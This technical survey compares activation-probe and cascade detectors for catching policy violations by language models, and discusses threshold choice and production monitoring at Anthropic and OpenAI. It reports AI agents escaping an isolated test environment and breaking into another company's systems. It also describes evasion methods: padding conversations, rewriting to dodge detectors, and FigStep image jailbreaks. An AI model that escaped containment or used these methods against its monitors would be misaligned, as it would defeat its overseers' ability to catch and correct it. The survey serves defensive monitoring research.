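A detector for one fixed policy doesn't need to use the written rule, because the labels on its training examples already reflect it. Not using the written rule becomes a problem when the operator edits it and expects the detector to change with it, or tells a regulator that the system checks a specific clause. Three recent methods try in different ways to tie the detector more closely to the written policy.

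### GAVEL: small elements joined by rules

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, borrows an idea from cybersecurity, where defenders share written rules for recognizing attacks. It trains detectors for small pieces of behaviour, called cognitive elements, and writes the policy as a logical formula over those elements. The 23 elements are seven instructions to the user (such as "buy" or "click/enter"), three tasks, six behaviours (such as "threaten") and seven topics (such as "taxation").

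For each element, GPT-4.1 writes a few hundred short sentences that express it. The operator then tells the monitored model to think about the element, for example making threats, while revising each sentence, and the system records the model's activations as it writes. Rozenfeld and colleagues found that this produced more accurate detectors than feeding in the sentences alone. Recording the output of the attention heads rather than that of the MLPs also raised the average detection rate from 82.3% to 95.5%. On Mistral-7B, the middle and later layers worked best.

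A small recurrent network then learns to predict the elements from these activations. It gives each element its own probability, so several can be present at one token. The system keeps a list of every element that has gone above its threshold within a window of recent tokens, and checks the rules against that list. The rule for online shopping scams is

$$c_{20} \land c_{21} \land (c_1 \lor \dots \lor c_7),$$

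where $c_{20}$ is personal information, $c_{21}$ is payment tools and $c_1$ to $c_7$ are the seven instructions to the user. The symbol $\land$ means "and", and $\lor$ means "or".

Suppose someone has set up a model to pose as a shop's customer support. The model first says that a refund has failed, and none of the elements in the rule is present. It then asks the customer for a full name and date of birth. The scores for "provide/give" ($c_6$) and personal information rise above their thresholds, which satisfies two of the three conditions. A few messages later, the model tells the customer to buy a gift card and read out the code. The score for payment tools also rises above its threshold, and the rule fires. The earlier request for personal information still counts because Rozenfeld and colleagues usually set the window to cover the whole conversation. The operator can attach an action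 to the rule, such as stopping the model or sending a scripted reply, though the experiments measured only detection.

The system can also give a rule a continuous score, the geometric mean of the probabilities of its required elements. If the probabilities are 0.9 for personal information, 0.8 for payment tools and 0.95 for an instruction, the score is

$$(0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.95)^{1/3} \approx 0.88.$$

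One missing element is enough to keep the score low. If the probability for payment tools were 0.05, the score would fall to about 0.35, whereas an ordinary average would still be 0.63.

This rule is weak because none of its conditions corresponds to fraud. A real shop's assistant that asks for a home address and tells the customer to pay through an app would also satisfy it. The rule for election propaganda has the same problem. It requires only that the model is creating content and that the topic is electoral politics, so an even-handed article about how to register to vote satisfies it. The rule language includes "not", the natural way to write an exception, but none of the paper's nine rules uses it.

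But the rules produced few false alarms on the test conversations. Rozenfeld and colleagues generated misuse conversations in nine categories, and 500 permitted conversations per category on closely related subjects. With Mistral-7B, the average AUROC was 0.99 and the average false positive rate rounded to zero. The shopping rule's false positive rate was 0% here but 14% in a separate comparison of activation types, so its performance seems sensitive to the set-up. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations, which may have made the elements easier to recognize than they would be in real traffic.

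On 1,000 ordinary conversations from two public collections, the system wrongly flagged 8.8% of those in one collection and 0.8% in the other. Both rates are far above the 0.1% at which Cunningham and colleagues compared their detectors, so an operator would probably need stricter thresholds or a second check.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also trained a classifier directly on the nine misuse categories, using the same kind of activations. Its average AUROC was only slightly lower, at 0.97, but it wrongly flagged 7% of permitted conversations on average and 35% of those related to phishing. They take this as evidence that detecting small elements works better than detecting broad categories. However, they list only malicious conversations as the classifier's training data, so it had no examples of permitted conversations about phishing to learn from. A classifier trained on both malicious and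 permitted conversations would have been a stronger test.

GPT-4, given the text and a description of each category, caught about 94% of straightforward violations, the same as GAVEL. When attackers padded the conversation with harmless text, GPT-4's average detection rate fell to about 23%, while GAVEL's stayed near 94%. Padding cannot remove an element that GAVEL has already recorded, just as it cannot lower the maximum of a probe's rolling means. But it can add unrelated elements, so a long conversation could satisfy a rule by accident. When a model rewrote tax scams to avoid detection, GAVEL caught 71% and GPT-4 caught 91%. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave attacks aimed at the elements themselves to future work.

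In GAVEL, the rule is a formula outside the neural network, so replacing it is certain to change which combinations GAVEL flags. This avoids rule blindness as long as the policy concerns the presence or absence of things GAVEL has elements for. GAVEL would not be enough for the bank's rule, because an operator who trained elements for "retail account" and "institutional account" would also need one for "balance above $1,000", and another if the limit changed.

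### Whitening: measuring distance from compliance

GAVEL requires someone to describe the violation in advance. In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) start from compliant exchanges instead. They estimate what activations look like when the model follows the policy, and flag exchanges whose activations are too far from this estimate.

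First, an operator splits the policy into rules, and GPT-4o writes user requests for each rule, with one compliant and one violating response. The operator runs the compliant exchanges through a model and saves the last token's activation at each layer. For one layer, let $\mu$ be the mean of these activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Whitening transforms an activation $x$ into

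$$y = W(x - \mu), \qquad \text{where } W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

After this step, compliant activations vary by the same amount in every direction. The score is the length of the transformed vector, and the system flags an exchange if

$$\lVert y \rVert_2 > \tau .$$

An invented example with two dimensions shows why the transformation is useful. Suppose the compliant activations have

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 8.5 & 7.5 \\ 7.5 & 8.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

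The two numbers tend to rise and fall together. Along the diagonal where both increase, the standard deviation is 4. Along the other diagonal, where one increases and the other decreases, it is only 1. Whitening measures the distance from the mean along each diagonal and divides it by that diagonal's standard deviation:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{1}{4\sqrt2} & \tfrac{1}{4\sqrt2} \\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} & -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} \end{pmatrix}.$$

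An exchange with the activation (14, 9) differs from the mean by (4, 4), a distance of about 5.7. Whitening turns this difference into (1.41, 0), which has a length of 1.41. A second exchange, with the activation (12, 3), differs from the mean by (2, −2), a distance of only about 2.8, but whitening turns this into (0, 2.83), which has a length of 2.83. With a threshold of 2, the system flags the second exchange and passes the first, even though the first is further from the mean in the original space. Whitening shrinks the first difference but not the second because compliant exchanges often vary in the direction of the first and rarely in the direction of the second.

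Rachmil and colleagues generate 100 examples for each policy category and estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the compliant ones among the first 80. Each activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, far more than the number of examples, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. They therefore keep only the 15 directions in which compliant activations vary most. They use the remaining 20 examples, both compliant and violating, to choose the layer and the threshold. They call the method "training-free" because no step adjusts weights by gradient descent, but it still needs labels.

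Discarding directions could hide some violations. If the two-dimensional example kept only its first diagonal, the second exchange would score 0 and pass. In practice, keeping only a few directions seems to help. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method was more accurate than an ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which also corrects for covariance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the results changed little as the number of directions kept varied from 10 to 50.

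Their main test was DynaBench, a set of mostly multi-turn text dialogues, each with a policy and a label. They report F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. On a test set where half the dialogues are violations, flagging everything would give an F1 of 67%.

| Detector | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|
| Whitening, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0% |
| Whitening, four other models | 66.8–78.4% |
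| DynaGuard-8B, fine-tuned for this task | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, given the policy | 70.1% |
| One linear probe for all categories | 63.8% |
| A linear probe for each category | 44.7% |

The linear probes used the same calibration examples as whitening. Rachmil and colleagues attribute the probes' poor results to the shortage of labelled violations. This seems plausible, since Wu and Wei's probes needed thousands of labels on a policy task. Modelling only compliant examples may therefore be sensible for an operator with very few violations to learn from.

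The detector's performance varied widely between policies. It wrongly flagged 41% of permitted exchanges about HIPAA, the US law on health data, compared with about 15% in most of the larger categories. The figure was 83% for policies on transactions, although that category made up only 0.5% of the test set. An exchange can be far from the compliant examples simply because it is unusual, so the detector may also flag a permitted request on an unfamiliar subject.

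#### When the deployed model's activations are unavailable

DynaBench contains finished dialogues and gives no access to the models that wrote them, so Rachmil and colleagues ran each dialogue through a second model, a surrogate, and read the surrogate's activations. An operator who uses a commercial model through an API can do the same. They prepare the mean, covariance and threshold on the surrogate, then send the surrogate the user's messages and the deployed model's response.

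Using a surrogate makes the method work with almost any text model, but it loses much of the benefit of reading activations, because the surrogate's activations show how the surrogate processes the text and cannot reveal anything about the deployed model that the text does not. Running another model also takes time. With Qwen2.5-7B, a check took 0.92 seconds on a surrogate and 0.03 seconds when the system reused the generating model's own activations. The surrogate was still faster than GPT-4o-mini, which took 1.47 seconds.

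The table's figures for whitening all come from surrogate models, so they show that whitening can work as an external filter. They are weaker evidence that a model's own activations reveal when it is breaking a policy.

Rachmil and colleagues also tested airline rules from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Whitening had an AUROC of 0.87 on records of 25 violating and 25 compliant real agent runs. With the threshold from its calibration examples, whitening had a lower F1 than GPT-4o-mini. It had a higher F1 only with a threshold chosen to fit the agent runs, so an operator would need some labelled runs from the real setting to set the threshold.

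#### Does the distance depend on the rule?

Sadhu and colleagues ran the whitening detector on their crossed cases, using the categories and thresholds that Rachmil and colleagues had published. Its AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance, and it never classified all four cases in a set correctly.

This test is hard because the method relies on examples of each policy, and Sadhu and colleagues gave it none for the new rules. An operator who calibrated it on the bank's current limits might get better results. But the test is evidence against using one set of categories for rules the detector has no examples of. It also shows that the good DynaBench score does not prove the detector can apply a rule to a case.

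The problem may lie partly in DynaBench. Sadhu and colleagues tested a classifier that only counts words in the dialogue, without access to the policy. It reached an AUROC of 0.982 when trained and tested on different parts of the test set, but did little better than chance on the test set when trained on the benchmark's separate training set. The wording shortcut is therefore specific to the test set. Rachmil and colleagues calibrated on their own examples, so there is no reason to think they exploited it, but a high score on this test set still does not show that a detector uses the policy.

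### AASE: probes trained on pairs

*AASE* (2026), a preprint from Google researchers, keeps the ordinary probe but changes its training examples. It describes three uses: detecting harmful content, checking an agent's actions for signs of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads), and detecting breaches of a company's policies.

These probes are trained on contrasting pairs which, like Wu and Wei's minimal pairs, are meant to separate the safety-relevant difference from topic and style. For example, if a bank forbids its assistant from promising investment returns, one response in a pair could explain a fund's risks while the other promises a profit from the same fund in the same tone.

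The researchers tested seven models from three families. The content probe detected 88 to 100% of 87 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark on six of the models. On 262 prompts from InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection, the action probe detected every attack on all seven models, with AUROCs from 0.88 to 1.00. The policy probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 on three company policies.

A 100% detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. A threshold low enough to catch every attack also flags every permitted case that scores higher than at least one attack. On the weakest model, the AUROC of 0.88 means that a permitted case outscores an attack in 12% of random pairs, so that threshold would flag at least 12% of permitted cases. The three policies are also too few to show how the method handles overlapping clauses or exceptions.

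The probe adds 0.002 milliseconds to a model that is already running. The *AASE* preprint reports total times of 19 to 92 milliseconds, depending on the model, and a detection rate of 88%, compared with 306 milliseconds and 50% for Llama Guard 3. Google Research's page on the paper lists a single time of 33 milliseconds. According to that page, a more sensitive threshold produces more false positives, so the comparison depends on the threshold as well as the model.

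AASE appears not to have been peer reviewed. Version 1 was posted on 24 March 2026, labelled "Preprint", on Zenodo, which hosts papers without reviewing them. Google Research's page also lists Zenodo as the venue. The near-perfect figures need independent replication before an operator relies on them.

Pairs also don't guarantee that a probe learns the clause. Sadhu and colleagues built their own probe from compliant and violating texts too, and deleting the rule made no difference to it. If the violating text in every pair sounds worse, a probe can succeed by detecting what sounds bad. Ruling this out would take pairs like the bank accounts, where one rule permits the same conduct that another forbids. Sadhu and colleagues do not list AASE or GAVEL among the detectors they tested, so how either would do on the crossed cases is unknown.

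### Choosing between the three

| | GAVEL | Whitening | AASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | About 300 sentences per element, plus conversations for setting thresholds | About 100 compliant and violating examples per policy category | Contrasting pairs for each kind of violation |
| When a clause changes | Edit the formula if the elements exist; otherwise add elements and retrain the detector | Write new examples, then recompute the statistics, layer and threshold | Write new pairs and retrain the probe |
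| What an auditor sees | The rule, its elements and the tokens that triggered them | The policy category and a distance | Which probe fired and its score |
| Inputs tested | Text in English, Spanish and Mandarin | Text dialogues and records of tool use | Text |

Labels are cheap for all three, because a language model can write most of the examples. Rachmil and colleagues estimate that the one-time preparation of their detector costs about $23 and takes less than 30 minutes. Checking that the examples match the policy is harder to automate. In an audit of 100 of their examples, people agreed 95% of the time with the model that checked the labels. That rate may be good enough for a clause on friendly tone but too low for one on medical records.

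GAVEL is the easiest to revise when a change involves things it already detects. But its existing "payment tools" element covers both gift cards and cryptocurrency, so if a company wants its assistant to discuss the first but not the second, someone has to split the element and retrain. Rozenfeld and colleagues released a tool that writes new elements and rules from a description. On samples from existing benchmarks, its detectors caught 76% of phishing guidance and 91 to 98% of violations in three other categories. These rates don't count false positives, so a rule that is too broad would also score well.

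GAVEL also gives an auditor the most to examine. In its paper, for example, the readable version of the phishing rule includes the instruction "grant", while the logical formula has the element for "provide/give". A reader can find this mismatch by comparing the two lines, whereas a mistake in what a probe has learned could go unnoticed until it causes errors. The auditor can also see which elements, such as "threaten", went above their thresholds and at which words, but the network that detects the elements is no easier to interpret than an ordinary probe.

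None of the three has been shown to handle a clause with numerical limits or several exceptions on its own. It seems more promising to use a fast detector to find relevant exchanges, such as those about dormant accounts, and then have a slower model reason through the current rule.

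## From a detector's score to an enforcement decision

The operator of a detector has to decide which scores lead to action and what that action is. The two choices depend on each other. A detector whose flags are usually wrong can still be useful if each flag only adds a line to a log, but it would do harm if each flag closed someone's account.

### What an operator can do with a score

These are the main options, roughly in order of how far they reach.

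| Action | What happens | Cost of a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The system stores the score and the exchange | Storage, and some of the user's privacy |
| Alert a reviewer | A person reads the exchange | The reviewer's time, and more of the user's privacy |
| Escalate | A slower classifier scores the exchange | Extra computation, perhaps a short delay |
| Withhold or stop the answer | The user gets a refusal or part of an answer | A permitted request goes unanswered |
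| Restrict the account | The user loses some features or the whole service | Someone who broke no rule loses access |
| Steer the model | The system changes activations, so the model writes a different answer | A permitted request gets a worse answer, perhaps without the user noticing |

Steering is the only intervention, and the other five are forms of monitoring. Steering comes last because an operator can leave it on for every exchange, whether or not the exchange is flagged.

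Most monitoring decisions are easy to reverse. If a threshold turns out to be too strict, the operator can apply a new one to the stored scores and restore any accounts people lost because of the old one. Steering is also easy to switch off, since it doesn't alter the model's weights. But by then users have already received the steered answers, and nobody knows what the model would have written without steering.

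Steering is harder to audit than monitoring. With monitoring, the operator can keep the original answer alongside the score and the threshold, so an auditor can check whether the flag was right. A useful record of steering would include what the system changed, at which layers and how strongly. It would also include an unsteered answer for comparison, so the operator would have to run the model twice.

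Monitoring has no effect on an exchange that scores below the threshold, while always-on steering changes the activations for every request, including harmless ones. An operator can limit steering to flagged exchanges, but it then depends on the detector and affects every permitted request that the detector wrongly flags. However, mild steering might leave the user with a usable answer where blocking would leave none, and always-on steering still has some effect when a detector would have missed the violation.

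An operator can also test monitoring on real traffic without affecting anyone, by scoring exchanges without acting on the scores. Engineers call this a shadow deployment. Testing steering takes more work, because its effects appear only in answers that the steered model has written.

### Setting the threshold

Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the lowest weighted average of error rates on validation data:

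$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau} \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $e_i(\tau)$ is the error rate on dataset $i$ at threshold $\tau$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on look-alike requests (legitimate security questions that resemble attacks).

In an invented example, an operator has one dataset of each kind and compares three thresholds. The last two columns show the weighted error, first with the weights above and then with the weight on missed attacks cut from 5 to 1.

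| Threshold | False alarms, ordinary | Missed attacks | False alarms, look-alike | Weights 50, 5, 2 | Weights 50, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 5% | 20% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 12% | 8% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 40% | 2% | 3.7% | 0.9% |

The best threshold is 0.5 when missed attacks have a weight of 5. Lowering the weight to 1 raises the best threshold to 0.8, where the detector misses 40% of attacks.

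Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, found that the detectors missed far too many, and changed it to 5. They published the results for both weights, and these are the figures for the probe design they selected:

| | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
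| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| False alarms, short look-alike requests | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Missed short attacks | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Missed long attacks | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The weights also determine which of the 100 training runs they keep, so some of the difference may come from using another run. The choice of weights mattered about as much here as many of the differences between probe designs, and it is a judgement about which errors are tolerable. Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms on look-alike requests acceptable. A company that sells to security professionals would probably give those requests a much higher weight, and it would also need to include some in its validation data. According to their list of datasets, Kramár and colleagues had none there, so the weight of 2 affected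 how they compared detectors but not where they set the threshold.

The weights apply to error rates, so a weight of 50 on false positives and 5 on false negatives does not mean that one false alarm is ten times as bad as one missed attack. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is an attack. In a million exchanges, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds about 10,000 false alarms, while raising the false negative rate by ten points adds ten missed attacks. Under these weights, the two changes are equally bad, so stopping one attack justifies about 1,000 false alarms. If one exchange in 100 were an attack, it would justify only about ten. An operator therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how common violations are to know what trade-off the weights imply.

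### When most flags are wrong

The frequency of violations, or base rate, also determines how much to trust a single flag. In a hypothetical set of a million exchanges with 100 violations, a detector flags 500 exchanges, 90 of them correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted | 410 | 999,490 | 999,900 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

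Recall, the share of violations the detector catches, is 90/100, or 90%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90/500, or 18%, even though the false positive rate is only 0.04%.

Precision changes with the base rate even if the detector stays the same. With 10 violations in the million exchanges, it would be about 2%, and with 1,000 it would be about 69%. Precision on a test set where half the examples are violations is therefore a poor estimate of precision in real traffic.

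A precision of 18% may be fine for alerting a reviewer, who would read 500 exchanges to find 90 violations. It is too low for restricting accounts, because most of the affected users would have done nothing wrong. Requiring several flags before a restriction may not protect these users, because the detector's errors on one user's exchanges are probably not independent. If they were independent, a user with 1,000 permitted exchanges would have about a 34% chance of at least one wrong flag at this false positive rate, and less than a 1% chance of three or more. But a toxicology student asks similar questions every day, and a detector that wrongly flags one of them is likely to flag the next. It seems safer to have a person read the exchanges before restricting an account, however many flags there are.

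### Passing doubtful cases to another classifier

A cascade can reduce wrong flags without running an expensive classifier on every exchange. A cheap detector screens everything and passes the doubtful cases on. Kramár and colleagues use a probe, a prompted language model and two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

$$
\text{decision} =
\begin{cases}
\text{permit} & \text{if } s(X) \le \tau_1 \\
\text{use the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s(X) < \tau_2 \\
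\text{flag} & \text{if } s(X) \ge \tau_2
\end{cases}
$$

If the thresholds were 0.2 and 0.9, a prompt scoring 0.05 would pass and one scoring 0.95 would be flagged, both without a call to the language model. A prompt scoring 0.6 would go to the language model.

The method for choosing thresholds starts with a cascade that sends every validation prompt to the language model. Each step then lets the probe handle either more of the lowest-scoring prompts, which it permits, or more of the highest-scoring ones, which it flags, depending on which adds less error per call avoided. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong. Continuing until the probe handles every prompt gives the lowest error available for each number of language model calls.

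For some budgets, the best policy of this kind would choose at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues advise against randomness in a misuse detector because attackers then benefit from trying again. The policy with the lowest error involves no random choice.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the best cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone and used Flash for under 10% of prompts. Sending more prompts to Flash raised the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive model, gave worse results than Flash at every cost, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

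The cascade's exact savings are less clear. Kramár and colleagues report sending 8% of prompts to Flash in their main results and about 3% in an appendix, and they estimate the cascade's cost at about a fiftieth of Flash's. But if prompts are of similar length, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. The uncertainty ranges for the cascade and Flash also overlap, and the researchers found the best operating point using the test data, which may slightly overstate the cascade's performance. The results are stronger evidence that the cascade has similar accuracy to Flash at a small fraction of the cost than that it is more accurate.

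McKenzie and colleagues used a different rule in their tests on detecting high-stakes conversations. They ranked conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. For the same amount of compute, this did better than the probe or the language model alone, sometimes even when the language model was weaker than the probe. But half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two classes. If only 100 exchanges in a million are violations, the median exchange is almost certainly permitted, and the operator would have to look much further up the ranking for doubtful cases.

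They also concluded that neither their probes nor most of the language models they tested could be used alone where false positives directly affect users. Their probes caught far more high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 20 to 40%. That rate would be far too high for refusals but may be acceptable for a first filter.

### Anthropic's production system

The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one threshold for escalation. A probe scores the exchange as the model writes, and a score above the threshold sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores:

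$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose the probe gives an exchange +3 and the classifier gives it −4. The final score is 1.65 − 1.8 = −0.15, so with a final threshold of 0, the exchange passes. If the classifier's score were −3, the final score would be +0.3 and the system would refuse.

Keeping the probe's score helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On a collection of past attacks, their scores agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining the external pair. The researchers tuned the weights in that experiment on the same attacks they used for testing, so the benefit may be somewhat overstated.

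Most of the compute savings come from replacing a small language model with a probe as the first filter. In an earlier cascade, a language model that used about a third as much compute as the Haiku classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% to that classifier. If running the Haiku classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, that cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first filter uses 77% of that. A probe takes almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the new system takes about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

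The 5.5% escalation rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The full system flagged 0.05% of queries. For every million queries, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the full system would flag about 500. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many flagged queries were real violations, so the 0.05% is not a false positive rate or a measure of precision.

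They compare four systems and report computation relative to their own version of the previous generation. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counts as detailed if it meets at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computation | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
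|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The new system uses 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation's classifiers. This is consistent with the system adding roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model, because the two percentages have different baselines.

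The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the original paper on these classifiers, but their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073% of queries. The cascade with the probe also refused about 140 more queries per million than the cascade of two language models.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system with the probe. They found the only high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. These results are encouraging, but one discovery is too few to rank the systems. If the new system were as easy to break as the cascade of two language models, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. Even if it were as easy to break as the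 previous generation, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming every attempt was equally likely to succeed. The tests also differed in their questions, the payments to testers and the models being guarded.

A bounty programme can also miss weaknesses. No participant found an attack that got detailed answers to every question past the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort.

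### Other probes in use

Anthropic has apparently gone beyond shadow deployment. The TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, November 2026) reports that the company already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

OpenAI uses activation probes inside the company to watch for misconduct by its own models, such as deception or unauthorized actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the probes as the first stage of a cascade. A model then reviews the flagged activity, an agent investigates it, a further automated investigation follows, and finally humans respond. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms.

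It also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag to the reviewing model. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, says this is because OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. A sample like this is useful for finding frequent misses but can easily contain no rare ones. The detector in the million-exchange example missed 10 violations, and there is about a 60% chance that a random 5% of the unflagged exchanges would include none of them. An operator with so few violations would need to collect samples for a long time to estimate how many the probe misses.

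OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when its agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of this replay. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

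We can't learn much about the probes from either case, because the reported times are for the whole system. NDTV Profit also reports that OpenAI's frontier training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. If this was already true in September, the probes played no part in the detection. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. It describes this monitoring as one of several layers of protection, which also include isolating models during training.

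Some probes have much narrower targets. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personal information for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire, a start-up that studies how models work internally, found that the probes performed about as well as a language model acting as judge and cost far less. These probes read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a small number of active features, and they carried over from synthetic training examples to real data much better than other probes did. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at its task. Goodfire says these probes work in real time and at scale.

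None of the performance figures from these systems is specific to images or audio. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts images, so the December traffic may have included some, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report separate escalation or refusal rates for images. The flag rate on photographs could be much higher than the overall 0.05% if photographs made up a small share of the traffic. Before blocking answers about images, an operator would need labelled examples with images to set the detector's threshold and measure its errors.

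## Detecting violations in models that take images and audio

If a model accepts images and audio, a user can put a forbidden request in a picture or speak it instead of typing it. In an attack called FigStep, a picture shows the title of a set of instructions, such as ways to set up illegal surveillance, above an empty numbered list. The typed text only asks the model to fill in the list. A detector has to recognize the request in text, images and speech, even though a single photograph can add hundreds of tokens to the input.

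The model's own refusals are also less reliable on such inputs, probably because most safety training uses text. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "mismatched generalization", meaning that a model learns to understand more kinds of input than its safety training covers. In tests reported in *The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2-VL-7B gave forbidden answers to 2% of requests whose typed text was openly harmful, but to 34% of FigStep requests. The rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has weaker safety training, were 76% and 80%. The two sets contain different requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Qwen2-VL's safety training covers typed text much better than text in pictures.

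### Which activations to read

In the request about the chemical bottles, the photograph supplies about three quarters of the tokens and the typed line less than 2%. If a detector averages all the activations, the image can outweigh the typed words, much as a long document outweighs a short forbidden passage within it.

Token order also affects what a probe can detect. In most language models, attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the photograph comes first, the activations at its tokens cannot depend on the question that follows, so a probe that reads only those tokens would give the same score whether the user asked how to store the chemicals safely or what to make with them. The activations at the prompt's last token can depend on everything before it, so that token is a natural choice for a multimodal detector. But one vector may not retain a small detail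 from a large image, and McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes did poorly on text conversations.

The choice of layer involves a similar trade-off. In the early layers, the model may not yet have combined the image with the question, while the last layers mostly prepare the next word. A detector can also wait and read the tokens of the answer. These may contain clearer evidence because the model has started to describe the image, but by then the model has already written part of the answer.

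### Measuring similarity to words of refusal

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that doesn't need a trained classifier. The detector converts the last prompt token's activation at every layer into vocabulary scores, using the step that models normally apply only to the final layer. It then measures how strongly those scores favour words associated with refusing.

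To choose the words, the researchers first collected a model's answers to harmful requests with images and picked out common refusal words such as "sorry". They then looked at the five highest-scoring words at each layer, added any new ones related to refusal, and repeated this until they found few more. The final list has 20 entries. The refusal vector $r$ has a 1 for each of these entries and a 0 for every other entry in the vocabulary. If $h_l$ is the vector of vocabulary scores at layer $l$, the refusal signal is the cosine similarity

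$$F_l = \frac{h_l \cdot r}{\lVert h_l \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}.$$

Suppose the whole vocabulary is "sorry", "illegal", "sure", "cake" and "blue", so that $r = (1,1,0,0,0)$. A layer with scores $(3,2,1,0,0)$ has a refusal signal of about 0.94, and one with scores $(0,1,3,2,0)$ has about 0.19.

Next, HiddenDetect chooses its layers. Jiang and colleagues ran six safe and six unsafe prompts through the model, some with images and some without, and averaged the signals for each group. In an invented model with six layers, the averages might look like this:

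| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Safe prompts | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Difference | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

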